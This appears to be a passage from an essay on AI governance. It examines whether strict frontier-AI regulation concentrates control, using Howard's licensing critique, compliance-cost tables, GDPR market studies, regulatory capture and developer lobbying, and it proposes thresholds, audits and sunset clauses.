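Enforcement would be weakest against the countries that matter most. The threat to withhold chips could work against a country that imports them, but it wouldn't deter the United States, whose companies design most of them, and it would stop working against China if China learned to make enough good ones. The nuclear system has the same weakness. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the IAEA can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where the same five can veto any action. An international AI agency could report that a great power was carrying out a forbidden training run, but it couldn't stop the run.

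## Does strict regulation put control in fewer hands?

A common objection to strict AI laws is that they would leave the technology to the companies that already have it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued this at length in July 2023, in reply to a paper by Anderljung and colleagues that discussed licences for frontier models.

### Howard's argument

Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee that users of a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. He reasons that a law demanding such a guarantee forces developers to keep the weights private and sell only a narrow service. The developers' staff can then use the full model for anything, while customers can do only what the service allows.

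Howard argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, people with full models will have more political power than people with restricted versions. Anyone who wants to compete will try to get a full model by theft, bribery or taking a job at the right company. Large firms and governments can also train their own. Howard put the cost at around $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Powerful AI would then belong to rich companies, states and criminals, and the public would have the restricted version. The owners could use their models to build better ones, so the gap would widen.

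Howard says that the rules would concentrate power and that they couldn't stop models from spreading. Both claims can be true only if stolen copies stay among a few people. If a thief posted the weights online, the rules would fail without having concentrated power.

Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The Hugging Face break-in is a serious problem for this view because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. Howard could call the test a use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the laboratory.

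His main prediction remains untested because no Western government has adopted a general licence for frontier models. He also warned that the EU AI Act might effectively ban open-source foundation models, but the final Act gave many of them lighter duties. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier under the milder laws that passed. A stricter law could still have the effect he feared through compliance costs, rules that only closed models can meet, or regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

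### What compliance costs do to a small firm

Suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $5 million a year on tests, records and audits. The table compares that law with one that exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Company's yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
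| $490 million | 1% | Nothing |
| $510 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without a threshold, the smallest firm would probably close or sell itself to the largest. A threshold exempts the smallest firm from the law, but gives the firm with $490 million in revenue a reason not to grow past it. If that firm keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, growing to $510 million would earn it another $2 million, but crossing the threshold would cost it $5 million. It would have to reach $540 million to be as well off as before.

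Some firms stop growing just below thresholds where more rules apply. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of French companies just below 50 employees, where many additional labour rules begin. An AI company that doubles its revenue every year would pass a threshold too quickly to care about it. A slower-growing one might prefer to sell itself to a large developer that already has a compliance department, which would concentrate the industry. Legislators could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties over two or three years after a company crosses the threshold.

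For frontier developers, computing costs are a much bigger barrier than compliance costs. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, and the $5 million in compliance costs adds less than 4%. Compliance costs matter more under use-based rules, because many of the firms that sell hiring or diagnostic software are small.

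### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the European Union on 25 May 2018, offers evidence from a related industry. It covers companies of every size and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that made each visit appear to come from France and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

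One week after the law took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. In advertising, which regulators had examined most closely, concentration rose by 25% at first and was still 6% higher at the end of the year. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version in *Management Science*, gives the same main figures.

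The temporary effect is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so ordinary growth may explain part of the recovery. The law also affected sites around the world, so Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group. European regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the rules. Strict enforcement might have made the concentration last.

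*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of total usage. The missing launches were probably a greater loss, because launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Developers apparently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so higher costs kept out successful apps as well as failures. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

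Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store at the same time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total in its store hardly changed that spring. Janßen and colleagues report that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as others, but either the law or Google's cleanup could explain this, because Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules.

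The Oxford researchers are probably right about many of the exits. Google's purge explains the drop in launches less well, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches in Apple's store also fell by about half. Neither side measured whether the largest app companies gained market share.

These studies are only a rough guide to the effects of AI regulation. The GDPR applied to millions of small businesses, whereas the main duties in California's SB 53 apply to a few rich ones, so it has few small firms to drive out. But AI buyers may choose vendors the way websites did. A company that fears a fine has a reason to buy from a supplier with a large legal department. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system might do the same, and exempting small suppliers wouldn't help them much if the hospital wanted to see an audit report. Small suppliers may therefore need cheap voluntary audits as well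 as an exemption.

### Rules that only closed models can meet

Howard points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights can never give the same safety guarantees as one who keeps an identical model closed, because anyone can retrain the published model for a new purpose. A law that demands such guarantees would exclude open-weight models even if it never mentioned them.

Whether strict regulation puts control in fewer hands depends on whether developers must carry out their duties before or after releasing a model. Before release, developers who publish their models' weights and those who keep them private can all test their models, publish the results and filter their training data. After release, only those who keep the weights private can monitor users or shut down every copy. California legislators addressed this problem in 2024 by limiting the shutdown requirement in SB 1047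 to models and copies under the developer's control. The bill's critics still feared that developers would stop publishing weights to avoid liability for what others did with them.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard distinguishes releasing a model (giving others the weights and code) from deploying it (running a system built on them). Legislators could use this distinction to put the duties that continue after release on whoever runs the model, such as a cloud company or a bank. An open-weight developer could then comply with the law, although a criminal running a private copy wouldn't.

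This solution doesn't work for a standard that the model itself must meet. Suppose a law prohibits releasing any model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, even after retraining. The law would apply equally to open and closed models. But no known safeguard survives every kind of retraining, so the most capable models might be legal only if their developers kept the weights private. That would concentrate control further, and legislators would have to decide whether the reduction in danger was worth it. Chatham House, a British policy institute, published an essay arguing that debates about AI risk often leave out the danger of centralised control. Both dangers belong in the comparison, though this doesn't show which is greater for a particular model.

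Strict control of the leading companies can also spread the technology. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, which ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes as de facto licensing. Restrictions that apply only to American closed models give customers a reason to download other models, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released the day after Anthropic disabled its models.

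### Who would capture the regulator, and for what?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. The technology changes quickly, the companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms have most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for advice, and the best-informed experts often work for the companies those officials want to regulate.

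Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. The R Street Institute draws on economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors. In AI, people who sincerely worry about safety may persuade the public that rules are necessary, while established companies influence the details in ways that raise their rivals' costs.

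Howard thinks a licensing board would be especially easy to capture because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* goes further and says lobbying for licences can itself be seen as capture. If the lobbying succeeded, companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

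But companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put some goals ahead of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others, thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews record what a small group of experts feared, not how often capture happens. Still, the risk of capture isn't by itself an argument for lighter rules, because light rules may be what the companies wanted.

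Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that AI companies are the only groups that might sway a regulator in their own favor. He says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. An AI regulator would also hear from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose incomes AI might reduce. If a doctors' association persuaded it to ban AI diagnosis, for example, both large and small developers would lose business.

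### What the laboratories have asked for

The large developers have taken different positions in their lobbying. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

Both sides have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

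According to ARI, each of the three leading developers had published its own plan for federal legislation by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's draft bill is much stricter than any American law in force because it would let regulators block dangerous models. OpenAI signed the July letter against premature restrictions on open weights, but Anthropic didn't.

Critics see a commercial motive in large AI companies' support for regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (Bolt, 2026) says the large companies' campaign for federal rules also targets open-source AI. A mandatory test that could block releases would probably stop some open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products on price.

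Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53 and had no reason to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. He says the same tests should apply to every sufficiently capable model, including those with open weights. OpenAI said in 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits.

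The reply about start-ups is convincing about compliance costs. But it doesn't fully answer Bolt, because a start-up that buys access to Claude doesn't compete with Anthropic as a laboratory that gives away a comparable model does. The pathogen example also shows that the same tests can have unequal effects. Still, a company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so it is better to judge a proposal by asking whether the rule would make sense if a developer with nothing to sell had suggested it, and whether a less restrictive rule would prevent the same harm.

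The laws passed so far look more like the weak regulation that Wei and colleagues' experts feared than the closed market that Howard described. California lets developers write the safety frameworks they have to follow. ARI says that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments or found ways round them. If these developers wanted strict laws to keep out competitors, they haven't yet got them in the United States.

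### Do strict rules need few developers?

Concentration can also make strict rules easier to enforce. For example, a regulator with 200 inspectors could assign 40 to each of five developers, but only two to each of a hundred. If a million people had their own copies of a model, the regulator could check the hosts and businesses that operate openly, but not everyone else.

A government that wants strict rules may start to prefer an industry with only a few large companies. The Chatham House essay cites the law professor Frank Pasquale's description of one such strategy, accepting "digital gigantism" and concentrating on regulating it. But very large companies are harder to punish, especially if the government depends on their products, and they can pay more lawyers than the regulator employs.

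A single developer would also leave inspectors with no other company to compare it to. If one of five companies claims that a safety test is impossible, the regulator can ask whether the other four perform it. Several identifiable developers are probably easier to regulate well than one dominant company or a million private users.

Howard doubts that governments could keep the number small anyway. He points out that volunteers could pool the graphics cards in their gaming computers to train a model, so enforcing a limit on training would mean monitoring everyone's machine. The numbers make this unlikely at the frontier. If each card contributed 10^13 useful operations a second, which is optimistic over home internet connections, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need

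10^26 ÷ (10^13 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 million cards

running day and night. Organising that in secret would be very hard. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* similarly rejects the idea that tracking AI chips amounts to mass surveillance. Howard's objection is stronger for smaller models, and would become stronger for large ones if better algorithms greatly reduced the computation they needed.

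He also suggests protecting the places and equipment someone could use to do harm, such as laboratories and machines that print DNA. Requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders works no matter who holds the weights, and it doesn't favour any AI developer. It can't replace rules for developers, because most cyberattacks have no similar checkpoint, but it reduces how much those rules have to achieve.

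### Can a law be strict without concentrating control?

Size thresholds are the most direct way to spare small companies compliance costs, and the American frontier laws already use them. But they can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators could give such companies a few inexpensive duties, such as reporting serious incidents and testing for biological risks, and have a public laboratory do the testing for free. The companies would then still be subject to safety rules without having to pay $5 million to comply.

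Competition law could stop large developers from using regulation to buy up their rivals. When a company close to a threshold agrees to a sale, the competition authority could ask whether compliance costs are the reason and block the deal if it would weaken competition. But competition cases are slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and waited almost five years for the ruling on remedies. Legislators would do better to write protections into the AI law, such as a rule that cloud companies can't refuse a developer for competing with them. Any waiver that lets developers coordinate on safety should also be narrow, temporary and public.

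Independent auditors reduce the regulator's dependence on what companies tell it, but audits have a fixed cost. After the Enron scandal, Congress required outside auditors to report on listed companies' financial controls. In 2010, it permanently exempted the smallest companies, which had complained about the expense. Four firms audit nearly all of America's largest companies, so an AI audit market might also become concentrated. A levy proportional to each developer's revenue could pay for the audits, and the regulator could choose the auditors. At 0.01% of revenue, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $5 million and one with $20 million would pay $2,000.

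ARI prefers to start with government examiners. They would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but would make it more important to protect the government from capture. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and finding independent funding for researchers. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* borrows from campaigns against tobacco and oil companies, and calls for binding rules on how officials deal with industry. Disclosing every meeting and publishing every draft a company submits would be an inexpensive first step.

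A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, addresses Howard's fear that bad rules will last because someone profits from them. Before renewing the law, legislators would have to check whether the market has become more concentrated and whether the danger was real. But a sunset clause can end a useful law just as easily. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Large developers could also use each renewal to bargain for weaker duties. A review every two years, with published figures on new entrants, mergers and compliance costs, would reveal problems sooner than the nine-year limit in ARI's blueprint.

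None of these measures would help an open-weight developer whose model fails a necessary safety standard. The developer could keep the weights and sell access, or wait until better defences made publishing them safe. To make an indefinite wait less likely, the law could require the regulator to repeat its assessment every six months and allow publication once the added danger was small. Other companies and researchers would then get the model, though late.
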